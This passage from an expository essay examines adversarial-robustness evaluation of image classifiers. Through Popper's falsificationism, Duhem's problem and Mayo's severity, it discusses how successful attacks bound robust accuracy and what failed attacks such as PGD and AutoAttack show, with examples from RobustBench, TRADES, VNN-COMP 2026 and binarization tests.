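- The average is taken over all the training data, so a few mislabelled examples are unlikely to decide the outcome. Popper similarly asked for a reproducible effect before rejecting a theory.
- Training tends to settle on small weights, which the authors compare to Popper's preference for simple hypotheses.

They also list differences. Scientists actively look for new evidence, whereas training usually reuses a fixed set of data and follows an automatic rule.

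The parallel about rejection is the weakest logically. Suppose one set of weights misreads 30 of 1,000 training bubbles and the next misreads 20. If the loss counts errors, the first hypothesis counts as falsified, but 20 bubbles also contradict the second, so by modus tollens both are false. Buchholz and Raidl accept this and say that they mean rejection, not disproof, following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who revised Popper's account along these lines. The comparison also fits a whole training run better than its individual steps, because the usual algorithm estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of examples and moves the weights without checking whether the average loss over all the data has fallen.

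Their account therefore supports the idea that training resembles science in its methods, but it has little bearing on whether failed attacks can establish robustness. They come closest to that question when they recommend giving the algorithm new, problematic data to make the final network more robust. Adversarial training already does something similar by searching for adversarial examples during training and teaching the network to classify them correctly.

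### Population robust accuracy as a probability

Buchholz and Raidl also remark that probabilistic hypotheses are not universal statements, so Popper's notion of falsification does not directly extend to them. Claims about population robust accuracy, p, are of this kind, because p is the probability that the pointwise claim is true of a new image from the same source. The test-set figure, r, is instead the average of a fixed number of truth values, each of which is decidable in principle for ReLU networks or digital images.

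Popper argued that a statement of probability rules out no observation. A run of heads of any finite length does not contradict the estimate that a coin has an even chance of landing heads, because such a run has a probability above zero. We should expect one in a long enough series of tosses. Observations cannot verify the estimate either, since no number of tosses shows that the frequency will stay at one half. In practice, we will still abandon the estimate if the coin lands heads every time.

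The same is true of the claim that p is 62%. Suppose we draw 10,000 images independently and know that the pointwise claim is false for every one of them. If p were 62%, the probability of this result would be 0.38¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴²⁰². That is not zero, so the claim and the result are logically compatible.

Popper saw this as a potentially fatal problem for the whole theory, because physicists do test probability statements. Someone who may always appeal to chance can explain anything. Popper imagined a world of randomly moving particles that, after an enormous time, happen to move for a while as the law of gravity requires. Such an account fits every observation and so has no scientific value.

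Popper's solution was a methodological rule that scientists should not explain reproducible regularities as accumulations of accidents. They may neglect extreme improbabilities, and if a deviation from the estimate keeps recurring, they should treat the estimate as falsified. The rule is a decision about how to do science and does not follow from logic.

For robust accuracy, the rule works much like an ordinary statistical test. Suppose a developer asserts that p is at least 62%, and that only 58% of 10,000 new images turn out to be robust. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, if the assertion is true, the probability of a shortfall of at least four percentage points is at most

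e^(−2 × 10,000 × 0.04²) = e⁻³² ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴,

or about 1 in 79 trillion. A critic could draw another 10,000 images to see whether the shortfall recurs. If it does, Popper's rule tells both sides to reject the claim, although no single image, and no finite number of them, has contradicted it.

The claim is easier to refute when p is 100%. A source of digital images has only finitely many possible outputs, so every image it can produce has a probability above zero. If p is 100%, all of these images are robust. A single adversarial example for one of them therefore proves that p is below 100%, without a rule about improbable events.

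## Successful attacks as upper bounds

Robust accuracy is the fraction of images for which the robustness claim is true, but researchers rarely know whether it is true for every image. A successful attack proves the claim false for one image, so attacks can set an upper bound on robust accuracy even while many images remain undecided.

### Deriving the bound

For each test image, let S be 1 if the model classifies the original correctly and no attack tried so far has found an adversarial example, and 0 otherwise. The average of S over the test set is the *empirical robust accuracy*. As before, R is 1 if the pointwise claim is true of the image and 0 if it is false.

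If S is 0, the model gets a known member of the perturbation set wrong (possibly the original itself), so R is 0 too. If S is 1, R may be 1 or 0. Either way R ≤ S, so for n images

(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n ≤ (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / n.

The left side is robust accuracy and the right side is empirical robust accuracy. The difference between them is the share of images that have an adversarial example no attack has found.

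The derivation puts no limit on that share. An attack that never succeeds leaves S at 1 for every image the model classifies correctly, so it gives a valid but useless upper bound, the model's ordinary accuracy.

### Combining attacks image by image

Suppose someone runs two attacks, A and B, on a test set of five images:

| Image | Original read correctly? | Attack A | Attack B | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
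| 1 | yes | fails | fails | 1 |
| 2 | yes | succeeds | fails | 0 |
| 3 | yes | fails | succeeds | 0 |
| 4 | yes | fails | fails | 1 |
| 5 | no | not needed | not needed | 0 |

Of the five images, 1, 3 and 4 survive attack A, and 1, 2 and 4 survive attack B. The two survival rates alone give an upper bound of 60%. The per-image results lower it to 40%, because images 2, 3 and 5 each have an adversarial example from at least one attack, so at most two images are robust.

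The rule is to take the worst result for each image across all attacks, then average over the images. This never gives a higher figure than the lowest average for any single attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend this method in their checklist for evaluating defences.

In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked a CIFAR-10 network with PGD and with C&W, an older attack that tries to keep the change small. PGD succeeded on 56.55% of the images and C&W on 56.28%, but 1.84% of the images were vulnerable only to PGD and 1.57% only to C&W. At least one of the two attacks succeeded on 58.12%.

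The attacks differ because they have slightly different objectives. PGD raises the loss, which usually depends only on the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Liu and colleagues describe an altered copy of one image that lowered this probability to 30.25% but still failed, because the most likely wrong label had only 20.24%. Another altered copy succeeded because it raised one wrong label to 57.45%, although the correct label stayed at 34.74%. The failed copy had the higher loss, 1.196 against 1.057.

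Adding an attack can change an S from 1 to 0 but never from 0 to 1, so the bound can only fall or stay the same, even if the new attack is weaker on average than the old ones. This holds as long as the model, the test images and the perturbation set are unchanged and every reported success is genuine.

### Published figures under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, measured how loose the published bounds of the time were. Their tool, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune it to a particular defence. It counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds:

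- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual loss;
- the same kind of search with a loss based on a ratio of score differences, which large scores cannot flatten as they did in the ballot study;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses the network's scores but no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, more than 30 for eight of those, and a few points for most of the rest.

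The exception was a network with a published figure of 52.81%, for which AutoAttack gave 52.84%. Its developers had used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. Both results are upper bounds, so they do not conflict, and the lower one is tighter.

The measured robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network depended heavily on the choice of attack. The published figure was 31.4%. A PGD variant with the usual loss left 89.48% of the images correctly classified, and a variant with a different loss left none. Robust accuracy cannot be lower than zero, so an upper bound of 0% must be exact, whereas a higher bound might not be.

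AutoAttack's figures can also be loose upper bounds. For a network with a defence called k-winners-take-all, the published robust accuracy was 52.4%. FAB broke none of the images that the network classified correctly, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%. All four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%, so the others broke 194 images that Square Attack missed. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, now lists 7.40% for the same network, based on a run with 30 restarts of Square Attack.

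Some of the drops that Croce and Hein report need careful interpretation. A few of the original papers had tested only part of the test set, and an upper bound for 1,000 images does not necessarily hold for all 10,000. Some developers had not released their trained networks, so Croce and Hein retrained them from the published code. Adversarial examples for a retrained network cast doubt on the original figure, but strictly they refute only claims about the retrained copy.

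### One network under successive attacks

The history of a single released network avoids these complications. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced a training method called TRADES. It penalizes a network for misclassifying the original images and for classifying altered copies differently, with an adjustable weight between the two penalties. The paper's main CIFAR-10 network correctly classifies 84.92% of the unaltered test images. The perturbation set allows each pixel value to change by up to 0.031, slightly less than the usual 8/255.

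Zhang and colleagues' attacks gave very different upper bounds on robust accuracy. L-BFGS, an early attack, left 81.58% of the images correctly classified, PGD with 20 steps left 56.61%, and PGD with 1,000 steps left 56.43%. The researchers reported robust accuracy "as high as ~57%".

On the project's code page, Zhang, Yu and colleagues, the same team, offer the trained network for download and list other people's attacks on it. In order of date, with AutoAttack placed by its publication, the results are:

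| Attack | Date | Images that survive | Lowest figure so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1,000 steps | original paper | 56.43% | 56.43% |
| FAB | June 2019 | 53.44% | 53.44% |
| MultiTargeted | October 2019 | 53.07% | 53.07% |
| ODI-PGD | February 2020 | 53.01% | 53.01% |
| AutoAttack | March 2020 | 53.08% | 53.01% |
| EWR-PGD | September 2020 | 52.95% | 52.95% |
| CAA | 14 December 2020 | 52.94% | 52.94% |
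| EWR-PGD, second entry | 20 December 2020 | 52.92% | 52.92% |
| ITA | August 2021 | 53.85% | 52.92% |

The network and its robust accuracy did not change during this time, but the upper bound fell by 3.51 percentage points, or 351 images out of 10,000. FAB alone accounts for 299 of them. From October 2019 to the end of 2020, the bound fell by only 15 more images. Perhaps few vulnerable images were left to find, or the newer attacks, several of which are variants of PGD, missed the same vulnerable images as the older ones.

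The upper bounds in the last column could also be tightened. Each is the lowest percentage from any single attack, but the five-image example shows that attacks should be combined image by image. Entrants submit a file with one altered copy of every test image, so someone with all the files could check whether, for instance, ITA fooled the model on any images where EWR-PGD failed. If it did, the combined upper bound is below 52.92%.

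More recent research has often tried to reach the same figures with less computation. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a loss that reduces rounding errors. On the TRADES network, 100 steps of PGD with this loss left 53.27% of the images correctly classified. This is close to the 53.08% that AutoAttack reaches in at least 4,900 steps, but it does not lower the bound.

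### The leaderboard in 2026

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every network it lists. If another evaluation finds a lower accuracy, the leaderboard reports it in a separate column, "best known robust accuracy". In April 2026, a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) led the CIFAR-10 table for changes of up to 8/255, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. The network classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, and 73.71% under AutoAttack. Its "best known" figure is also 73.71%, so RobustBench had recorded no stronger attack on it.

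The runner-up, MeanSparse, adds an extra operation to the leading network. AutoAttack gave this modified version 75.28%, which would have put it in first place, but PGD variants that use a smooth substitute for the extra operation when calculating gradients lowered its best known figure to 73.10%. The same thing happened on RobustBench's table for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels, where the MeanSparse version of the leading network fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, just below the leader's 42.66%.

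Reversals like these are possible because two upper bounds do not determine which network is more robust. If at most 73.71% of one network's images are robust and at most 73.10% of another's, the true figures could be 60% and 70%. A leaderboard of this kind ranks networks by their accuracy under the strongest attacks tried so far, so a network may rank highly because it has an unusual weakness that those attacks miss.

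Some corrections are much larger. A 2021 network with a component based on differential equations scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. When evaluators also tried altered images made to attack the network it was based on, its score fell to 64.20%, which means it misclassified 708 more images.

The leaderboard also misses some results. It lists 53.08% as the best known figure for the TRADES network, though the project's own page has shown 52.92% since 2020. According to the leaderboard, this network's limit was 0.031 rather than 8/255. The bound is still valid at 8/255, because every change allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one. An adversarial example found at 8/255, however, might exceed the 0.031 limit.

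A new attack can still lower robustness figures by several points if the older evaluation used only one method. SDM, an attack that Liu and colleagues published in May 2026, is designed to raise the most likely wrong label above the correct one in several stages. On four larger CIFAR-10 networks that they had trained, it succeeded on an average of 56.56% of the images, 4.57 points more than AutoAttack's PGD variant with the usual loss. SDM alone did about as well as the full AutoAttack ensemble, and the two combined succeeded on more images than either alone. These tests don't change the leaderboard's figures, because attacking other networks doesn't refute a claim about the leading one.

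Shortened tests have the opposite effect. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* evaluates networks with three of AutoAttack's four attacks, 40 steps instead of 100, and a quarter of the test images. Its figures are about half a point higher than RobustBench's for the same networks. A new defence that beat the leaderboard by half a point under this shortened test might therefore be no improvement.

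### When a counterexample counts

The inequality R ≤ S depends on every reported success being genuine. If an attacker counts 200 invalid images as adversarial examples on a test set of 10,000, S may be two points too low and may no longer be an upper bound on R.

A counterexample must belong to the perturbation set. For the TRADES network, Zhang and colleagues require every submitted pixel value to lie between 0 and 1 and within 0.031 of the original. If the claim covers only ordinary images with 256 brightness levels, an image with a pixel value of 0.2001 is outside the set. Attack programs usually work with values between these levels, and rounding them to the nearest level could restore the correct answer.

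An attack counts as a counterexample only if the reference label is right. In practice, an answer is considered "wrong" when it differs from the label in the test set. If someone labelled a photograph of a cat "dog", a network that answers "cat" for an altered copy has made no mistake. Label errors affect ordinary accuracy in the same way, so the problem is not specific to attacks.

A successful attack sets an upper bound on a model's robustness only if the attacker used that model with the right settings. Carlini and colleagues urge researchers to release the exact network they evaluated, since results for a different one may not be comparable. They add that one team of attackers spent five times as long rebuilding other people's defences as testing them. RobustBench applies this condition to the k-winners-take-all network. It lists the network at 7.40% and mentions only in a note that a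 separate study, which attacked another network with the same defence, found that just 0.16% of images survived the attack.

Finally, other people must be able to reproduce the wrong answer. For a deterministic network, they need only the image, the weights and the software. With a defence that adds random numbers, one wrong answer could be a rare accident. Croce and Hein tested such defences separately, running each evaluation five times and reporting averages, so the result is a statistical estimate rather than a count of counterexamples.

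### Basic statements and auxiliary assumptions

Popper faced the same question about science in general, since a report that contradicts a law refutes it only if the report is acceptable. He called such reports *basic statements*. A basic statement asserts that an observable event is happening at a particular place and time, for example that a white raven is in a certain cage this afternoon. It must be able to contradict a theory, and other people must be able to test it.

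Popper did not think that basic statements were certain. Seeing a white bird may lead someone to accept a report that it is white, but it does not prove the report, since the bird might be painted. Scientists can test a basic statement by deriving others from it, such as what will happen if someone washes the bird. They can test those in turn, so the process has no natural end. Popper held that scientists stop where they can easily agree, and he compared their decision to a jury's verdict, which settles a question of fact by an agreed procedure.

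The basic statement behind an adversarial example is something like "this file, run through this network on this computer, produced the answer 'gibbon'". This statement is also open to doubt, because the computer might be faulty or the program might have loaded the wrong weights, but it is unusually easy to test further. Anyone can repeat the run on other hardware. For a ReLU network, they can also recompute the answer in exact fractions, because the network uses only addition, multiplication and comparison, and a computer stores every weight as a fraction. Physical scientists have no such calculation to settle what happened in an experiment.

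Popper also thought that a few stray reports should not overthrow a theory. He required a reproducible effect, described by a *falsifying hypothesis*, a modest general statement that scientists can test and confirm. In his example, a family of white ravens in the New York zoo would refute "all ravens are black", because anyone can go and look. An adversarial image in a public file can refute a robustness claim in the same way. The falsifying hypothesis is that the network will give the wrong answer whenever anyone runs it on that file, and checking this usually takes less than a second.

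The French physicist Pierre Duhem raised a more serious difficulty in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). A physicist, he argued, never tests a hypothesis on its own. To derive a prediction, the physicist must combine the hypothesis H with auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₖ about instruments, conditions and other parts of physics. If the prediction fails, logic shows only that

not (H and A₁ and … and Aₖ),

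so at least one of them is false, but not which. Duhem's best-known example is Léon Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. Newton's followers held that light consists of particles and predicted that it would travel faster in water than in air. Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem thought that this refuted the whole system of Newtonian optics taken together. A determined physicist could have kept the particles and changed some other assumption, for instance about how water acts on them.

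An adversarial example has the same logical form. Here H is the pointwise claim, and the auxiliary assumptions are the conditions above: the image is in the perturbation set, the label is right, the weights are the ones the claim is about, and the computer ran the network correctly. Together, H and these assumptions imply that the network answers correctly. If it doesn't, a defender can in principle blame H or any of the assumptions.

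In practice, this defence soon fails. Duhem's problem is hard because the auxiliary assumptions in physics are often general theories, no easier to establish than the hypothesis under test. The assumptions behind an adversarial example are mostly particular facts that people can check separately, without first deciding whether the network is robust. They can subtract pixel values to check that the image is in the set, compare two files to check that the weights are the right ones, and repeat the run on a second computer.

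Only the label needs human judgement. When ε is small, the altered image looks the same as the original, so a defender who disputes its label must usually dispute the original's label too. The computer's numerical behaviour needs more thought, because two correctly working programs can disagree about an image that lies almost exactly on the boundary between two answers.

### Disagreements at VNN-COMP 2026

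Verification researchers have written rules for these borderline cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a yearly contest between verifiers, programs that try to prove or refute claims such as pointwise robustness. For each task, the organizers supply a network, a precise specification of the property and a time limit. A verifier can answer that the property holds or that it is violated. A correct answer earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and an incorrect answer loses 150.

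The organizers usually do not know the right answer in advance. When two verifiers disagree, the one that claims a violation counts as correct if and only if it supplies a valid counterexample.

This division follows from the logic of the two claims, since one run of the network can confirm a violation but not a property of the whole set. The rule can still give a wrong result when a violation exists but the verifier that reported it submits a faulty counterexample. The contest then counts the opposing verifier's answer as correct, even though the property is false.

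Rounding complicates the task of checking an input. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by no more than a small fixed tolerance. The toy network from earlier shows why this causes trouble. It outputs "marked" if 10h is greater than 0.5, where h = max(0, a + b − 0.5). If each pixel of the empty bubble a = b = 0.2 can move by up to 0.075, the darkest permitted image has a = b = 0.275, for which h is 0.05 and 10h is exactly 0.5. The output is still "empty", so the pointwise claim is true, though only just.

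Suppose the organizers allow each pixel an extra 0.0001. A verifier can then submit a = b = 0.2751, for which 10h is 0.502 and the answer is "marked". This verifier has an accepted counterexample to a claim that another verifier has correctly proved. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance on the input changes the problem the verifiers were supposed to solve.

In 2026 the organizers therefore checked inputs against the original specification with no tolerance. They ignored verifiers' submitted output values and recomputed them with fixed software versions, including ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, a program that runs networks stored in a standard format. If the input was inside the set and the recomputed output violated the property, the counterexample was valid, and any verifier that had declared that the property held was wrong.

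The organizers kept a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ for the output alone, because a verifier may do arithmetic in a different order from ONNX Runtime and so get a slightly different score. If a submitted input lies inside the set but its recomputed output misses a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, they do not penalize the verifier that submitted it. They also do not treat the input as proof that another verifier is wrong, so both answers stand and the contest does not decide between them.

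These rules resemble Popper's jury more than a mathematical proof. By specifying the software, the organizers turn one of Duhem's auxiliary assumptions into a convention. In the contest, the network's output is whatever ONNX Runtime computes. Everyone can reproduce the verdict, but many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, which may give a different result.

The toy network shows this too. Standard 64-bit numbers cannot represent 0.275 exactly, and for a = b = 0.275 the program calculates 10h as about 0.5000000000000004. Because this is greater than 0.5, the program outputs "marked" where exact arithmetic gives "empty". Under a rule that accepts the program's output, this image would count as a valid counterexample to a claim that is mathematically true. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that such borderline cases remain and that no choice of software would remove them.

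Most attackers can avoid such cases by looking for an image further from the boundary. In Liu and colleagues' example, the successful copy scored 3.367 for the wrong label and 2.864 for the correct one. The difference is about 5,000 times the contest's tolerance, so ordinary rounding would not reverse the answer. FAB is an exception because it searches for the smallest change that works. Croce and Hein note that the images it returns lie on or very close to the boundary, where a slight variation in the network is likely to undo the misclassification.

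## What failed attacks support

When an attack fails on an image, either the image has no adversarial example or the attack failed to find one. Anyone who treats empirical robust accuracy as the true robust accuracy assumes that the attack finds an adversarial example whenever one exists.

A short calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Let c be the share of test images that a model reads correctly before anyone alters them, and s the share that also survive the attack. Call an image vulnerable if the model reads it correctly but it has an adversarial example. The attack's *detection rate*, d, is the share of vulnerable images on which it succeeds. The attack succeeded on c − s of the images, so the vulnerable share is (c − s)/d, and

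robust accuracy = c − (c − s)/d.

Suppose a model reads 90% of the images correctly and 60% survive the attack:

| Detection rate | Vulnerable images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 60% |
| 90% | 33.3% | 56.7% |
| 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 33.3% | 90% | 0% |

The published figure would be 60% in every row.

### Corroboration

To explain why scientists rely on theories they cannot verify, Popper said that a theory is *corroborated* when it has survived severe tests. Corroboration is an assessment of the theory's past performance and does not make the theory probable. Survival alone is not enough, because anyone can invent theories that fit existing observations.

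The severity of the tests matters more than their number. Popper considered Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron better corroborated than "all crows are black", although far more observations agree with the claim about crows. Repeating a similar test soon adds little support, but a test in a new area can add a lot. By this standard, if 1,000 restarts of PGD have failed on an image, another 1,000 failures add little support for the claim that the model is robust on that image. A failed Square Attack adds more, because it does not use gradients.

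Popper also held that a theory can be better corroborated if it rules out more. Surviving an attack at ε = 8/255 therefore counts for more than surviving it at 1/255. Robustness at 8/255 implies robustness at 1/255, so it is the bolder claim and can never be the more probable one. This is why Popper refused to treat corroboration as a kind of probability.

Popper also argued that in a sufficiently large universe, no finite set of observations can give a universal theory a probability noticeably above zero. This argument does not apply to a pointwise claim about digital images, because such a claim covers finitely many images. Someone who does not know whether the claim is true can therefore reasonably give it even odds.

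The value of a failed attack as evidence depends on the attacker's skill, so it is unclear until someone measures that skill. Popper rejected a way of rating hypotheses for a similar reason. The rating would have compared the tests that favoured a hypothesis with those that gave no clear result, which would have made it depend on the experimenter's skill.

### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo builds a theory of evidence on this point. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two conditions for data to support a hypothesis:

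- The data agree with the hypothesis.
- If the hypothesis were false, it would probably not have passed the test so well.

A failed attack always meets the condition about agreement. It meets the other condition only if it has a high detection rate, meaning that it would probably have found an adversarial example if one existed. Mayo adds that a sincere search for flaws is not enough, although some readers of Popper have thought it was. For example, a researcher can sincerely run an attack that misses adversarial examples because of a programming error.

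Like Popper's corroboration, severity measures how well someone has tested a claim, not how probable the claim is. It applies to the whole procedure, including the choice of what to publish. Suppose three attacks each have a 60% chance of exposing a vulnerable image, independently of the others. A developer who runs all three and counts any success will expose the image with probability 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%. A developer who runs the same attacks but publishes only a failure if any attack fails will expose it only if all three succeed, which has probability 0.6³, or 21.6%. Both could truthfully report a failed attack, although the first developer's procedure is the more severe test.

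Severity is easiest to establish when statistical theory provides the error rates. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) uses Mayo's idea to check, for example, whether an algorithm for university admissions predicts an applicant's race or gender as well as it predicts success. The check is a statistical test on a sample of people, designed so that an algorithm with this flaw will probably fail. No comparable calculation exists for PGD on a large network, because PGD's success depends on the shape of the loss around each image.

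### From detection rate to probability

Bayesians treat probability as a degree of belief and revise it as evidence arrives. Let p be the probability that an image is robust before the attack, given that the model reads the original correctly. If the image is robust, the attack is certain to fail. If it is not, the attack fails with probability 1 − d. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(robust, given that the attack failed) = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − d)].

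If 500 of 1,000 images are robust and 500 are vulnerable, an attack that detects 90% of the vulnerable images succeeds on 450 and leaves 550, of which 500 are robust. The probability that a surviving image is robust is therefore 500/550, or about 0.91. An attack that detects only 20% succeeds on 100 and leaves 900, so the probability is 500/900, or about 0.56.

The starting probability matters too. If only 10% of the images are robust, surviving the 90% attack raises the probability that an image is robust from 0.10 to 0.53. A second attack with the same detection rate would raise a probability of 0.91 to 0.99 if the two attacks miss images independently, but would leave it unchanged if both miss the same images.

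The TRADES network from the previous section provides real figures. It classifies 84.92% of the test images correctly, and later attacks showed that at most 52.92% are robust, so at least 32.00% are vulnerable. L-BFGS had succeeded on 3.34% of the test images, so it detected at most 10% of the vulnerable ones. PGD with 1,000 steps had succeeded on 28.49%, so it detected at most 89%. At most 65% of the images that survived L-BFGS were robust, compared with at most 94% of those that survived PGD.

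Mayo criticizes a common Bayesian method, the Bayes factor test, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. One complaint is that the comparison ignores how often the testing procedure would mislead. This has little force here, because the detection rate is part of the formula. (A Bayesian who knows that a developer publishes selectively must use the detection rate of the whole procedure, 21.6% in the earlier example.)

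Mayo's other complaint is that the two hypotheses may not cover every possibility. Suppose that of 1,000 images, 500 are robust, 250 have adversarial examples that PGD always finds, and 250 have adversarial examples that PGD never finds because the gradients are flat. PGD fails on 750 images, and only two-thirds of them are robust. Someone who compares only the robust images with those whose adversarial examples PGD always finds will mistake its failure for proof of robustness.

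### A million random samples

The formula needs a detection rate. For random sampling, probability theory can supply one, and it can be extremely low.

If a tester draws a million random members of an image's perturbation set and the model answers correctly on all of them, the tester can be 95% confident that adversarial examples make up no more than about 3 in a million members of the set. If their share were q, the probability of this result would be (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 3 in a million. Within that limit, a perturbation set of 10³⁷⁸⁰ images could still contain about 3 × 10³⁷⁷⁴ adversarial examples.

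The linear ballot classifier shows how badly random sampling can fail. Suppose all 2,000 weights have a magnitude of 0.1, the empty bubble's total is 5 below the threshold, and every pixel can move eight levels either way. Moving every pixel by seven or eight levels in the harmful direction raises the total by at least 5.49, which changes the answer. Each pixel has two such choices, so the set contains at least 2²⁰⁰⁰ adversarial examples.

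An attack that uses the signs of the weights succeeds in one step, but random changes mostly cancel out. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a random member of the set crosses the threshold is below 10⁻²⁷⁵, so a million samples have less than a 10⁻²⁶⁹ chance of including an adversarial example. If all million fail, someone who began with even odds should still put the probability of robustness at 0.5, correct to more than 260 decimal places.

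The million samples do support a claim of high probabilistic robustness.

### Attacks compared with exact answers

Researchers can directly measure how much attacks miss on small networks. Marro and Lombardi did this for about 2,300 test images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained nine networks for each dataset, using three designs and three training methods, two of which included adversarial training.

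For each image, the UG100 dataset records the closest adversarial example found by any of seven methods, which were six published attacks, including PGD and C&W, and the addition of random noise. It also includes results from MIPVerify, an exact solver that can find the closest adversarial example that exists. The experiment took about 45,000 hours of processor time.

The attacks came close to the exact answers. On average, the distance they found was 4.09% too large for MNIST and 2.21% too large for CIFAR-10. Faster settings, which took about eight hours on one desktop computer, gave overestimates of 4.65% and 2.04%, so the extra computation made little difference.

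If the attacks overestimate the distance to the closest adversarial example by 2.21%, few verdicts at a fixed ε would change. At an ε of eight grey levels, the verdict would be wrong only when the closest adversarial example is between 7.83 and 8 levels away. This is the best evidence that failed attacks can be informative, even though Marro and Lombardi proved that finding adversarial examples is hard in the worst case.

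Several features of the experiment limit how far the result extends. The networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, compared with 568,033 in the ballot study's ResNet-20, and even the ordinarily trained ones classified only 48% to 56% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. The averages also leave out cases in which the solver could not establish the exact distance, about 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10, and attacks may do worst in those cases. Marro and Lombardi caution that the results may not hold for other data or for networks with other defences.

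To see which attacks mattered, Marro and Lombardi also measured how reliably the distances found by different groups of attacks predicted the exact distance. Three well-chosen attacks did almost as well as all seven on most measures, and dropping random noise and the one-step gradient attack made practically no difference. They concluded that the choice of attacks matters more than the number.

### The binarization test

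Exact solvers are too slow for most networks in use, but researchers can still test an attack on a problem they know has a solution. The simplest way is to remove the limit on changes. Mahmood and colleagues did this in the ballot study, and some attacks still failed.

This check catches only very weak attacks, since finding an adversarial example is much harder when ε is small. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a harder one called the binarization test. It plants an adversarial example inside the usual perturbation set. For most networks, it works like this:

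1. Take a test image and make random altered copies of it, some well inside the perturbation set and others at the full distance ε.
2. Run the original and all the copies through the network up to its last layer. Zimmermann and colleagues call this part the feature extractor, and leave it unchanged.
3. Train a new last layer, or readout, to label the original and the inner copies 0 and the outer copies 1. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this image.
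4. Run the attack from the original evaluation on the new network, starting from the original image. Every outer copy is an adversarial example, so if the attack fails, it has certainly missed one.
5. As a comparison, draw about as many random members of the perturbation set as the attack tried, and see whether any of them gets the label 1.

The attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 95%. Keeping the feature extractor matters because the extractor usually contains whatever hampers the attack, such as a rounding step. The comparison with random sampling shows how easy the test is. A high score means little if random sampling does nearly as well as the attack.

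Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original evaluations of 11 failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

A defence by Sarkar and colleagues had a published robust accuracy of 60.15%. The attack in its evaluation found the planted adversarial example for only 4% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues traced this to a code error that let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After they fixed the error and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted example for 100% of the images, and the defence's robust accuracy fell to 1% or less.

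The other, by Yang and colleagues, used a detector to reject suspicious images. An attack on such a defence must change the answer without setting off the detector, but the original attack did not account for the detector. It scored 26% when the planted image had to escape detection and 63% in a reversed test, where the image had to set off the detector. An attack that targeted both the answer and the detector scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

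The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, the attack was designed to change the network's answer rather than make it wrong, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The test cannot detect this error because the new network's initial answer is always correct. In the other, random sampling found the planted examples more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

Moving the new network's decision boundary closer to the planted copies makes the test harder, because it leaves fewer adversarial examples to find. For one defence, Zimmermann and colleagues found that this lowered the scores of two weak attacks, while FAB still scored 100%. They recommend starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack succeeds on almost every image, then comparing the attack with random sampling. A score therefore depends on the setting as well as the attack, and does not directly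 estimate how often the attack would find adversarial examples that nobody planted.

### Later measurements of attack strength

The two rates were far apart in a later case. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examined a defence that combines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. The defence had done well under AutoAttack. When its developers allowed unlimited changes to an image, an attack aiming for "cat" produced cat-like features, which suggested that the gradients were useful. But the original attack found only 60% of the planted adversarial examples in a binarization test.

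Zhang and colleagues then improved the attack in stages, testing it on 100 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255:

| Attack | Images still read correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Altered images made on a simplified version of the network | 32.6% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% |
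| Best of two teams' attacks | 10.9% |

The final attack exposed about 78 percentage points of vulnerable images, of which AutoAttack had found 27. Its detection rate was therefore at most about 35%, well below the 60% for planted examples. Putting 60% into the formula at the start of this section would have given a robust accuracy of about 44%, four times the final figure. (These are averages over ten runs of a randomized defence, so the calculation is approximate.)

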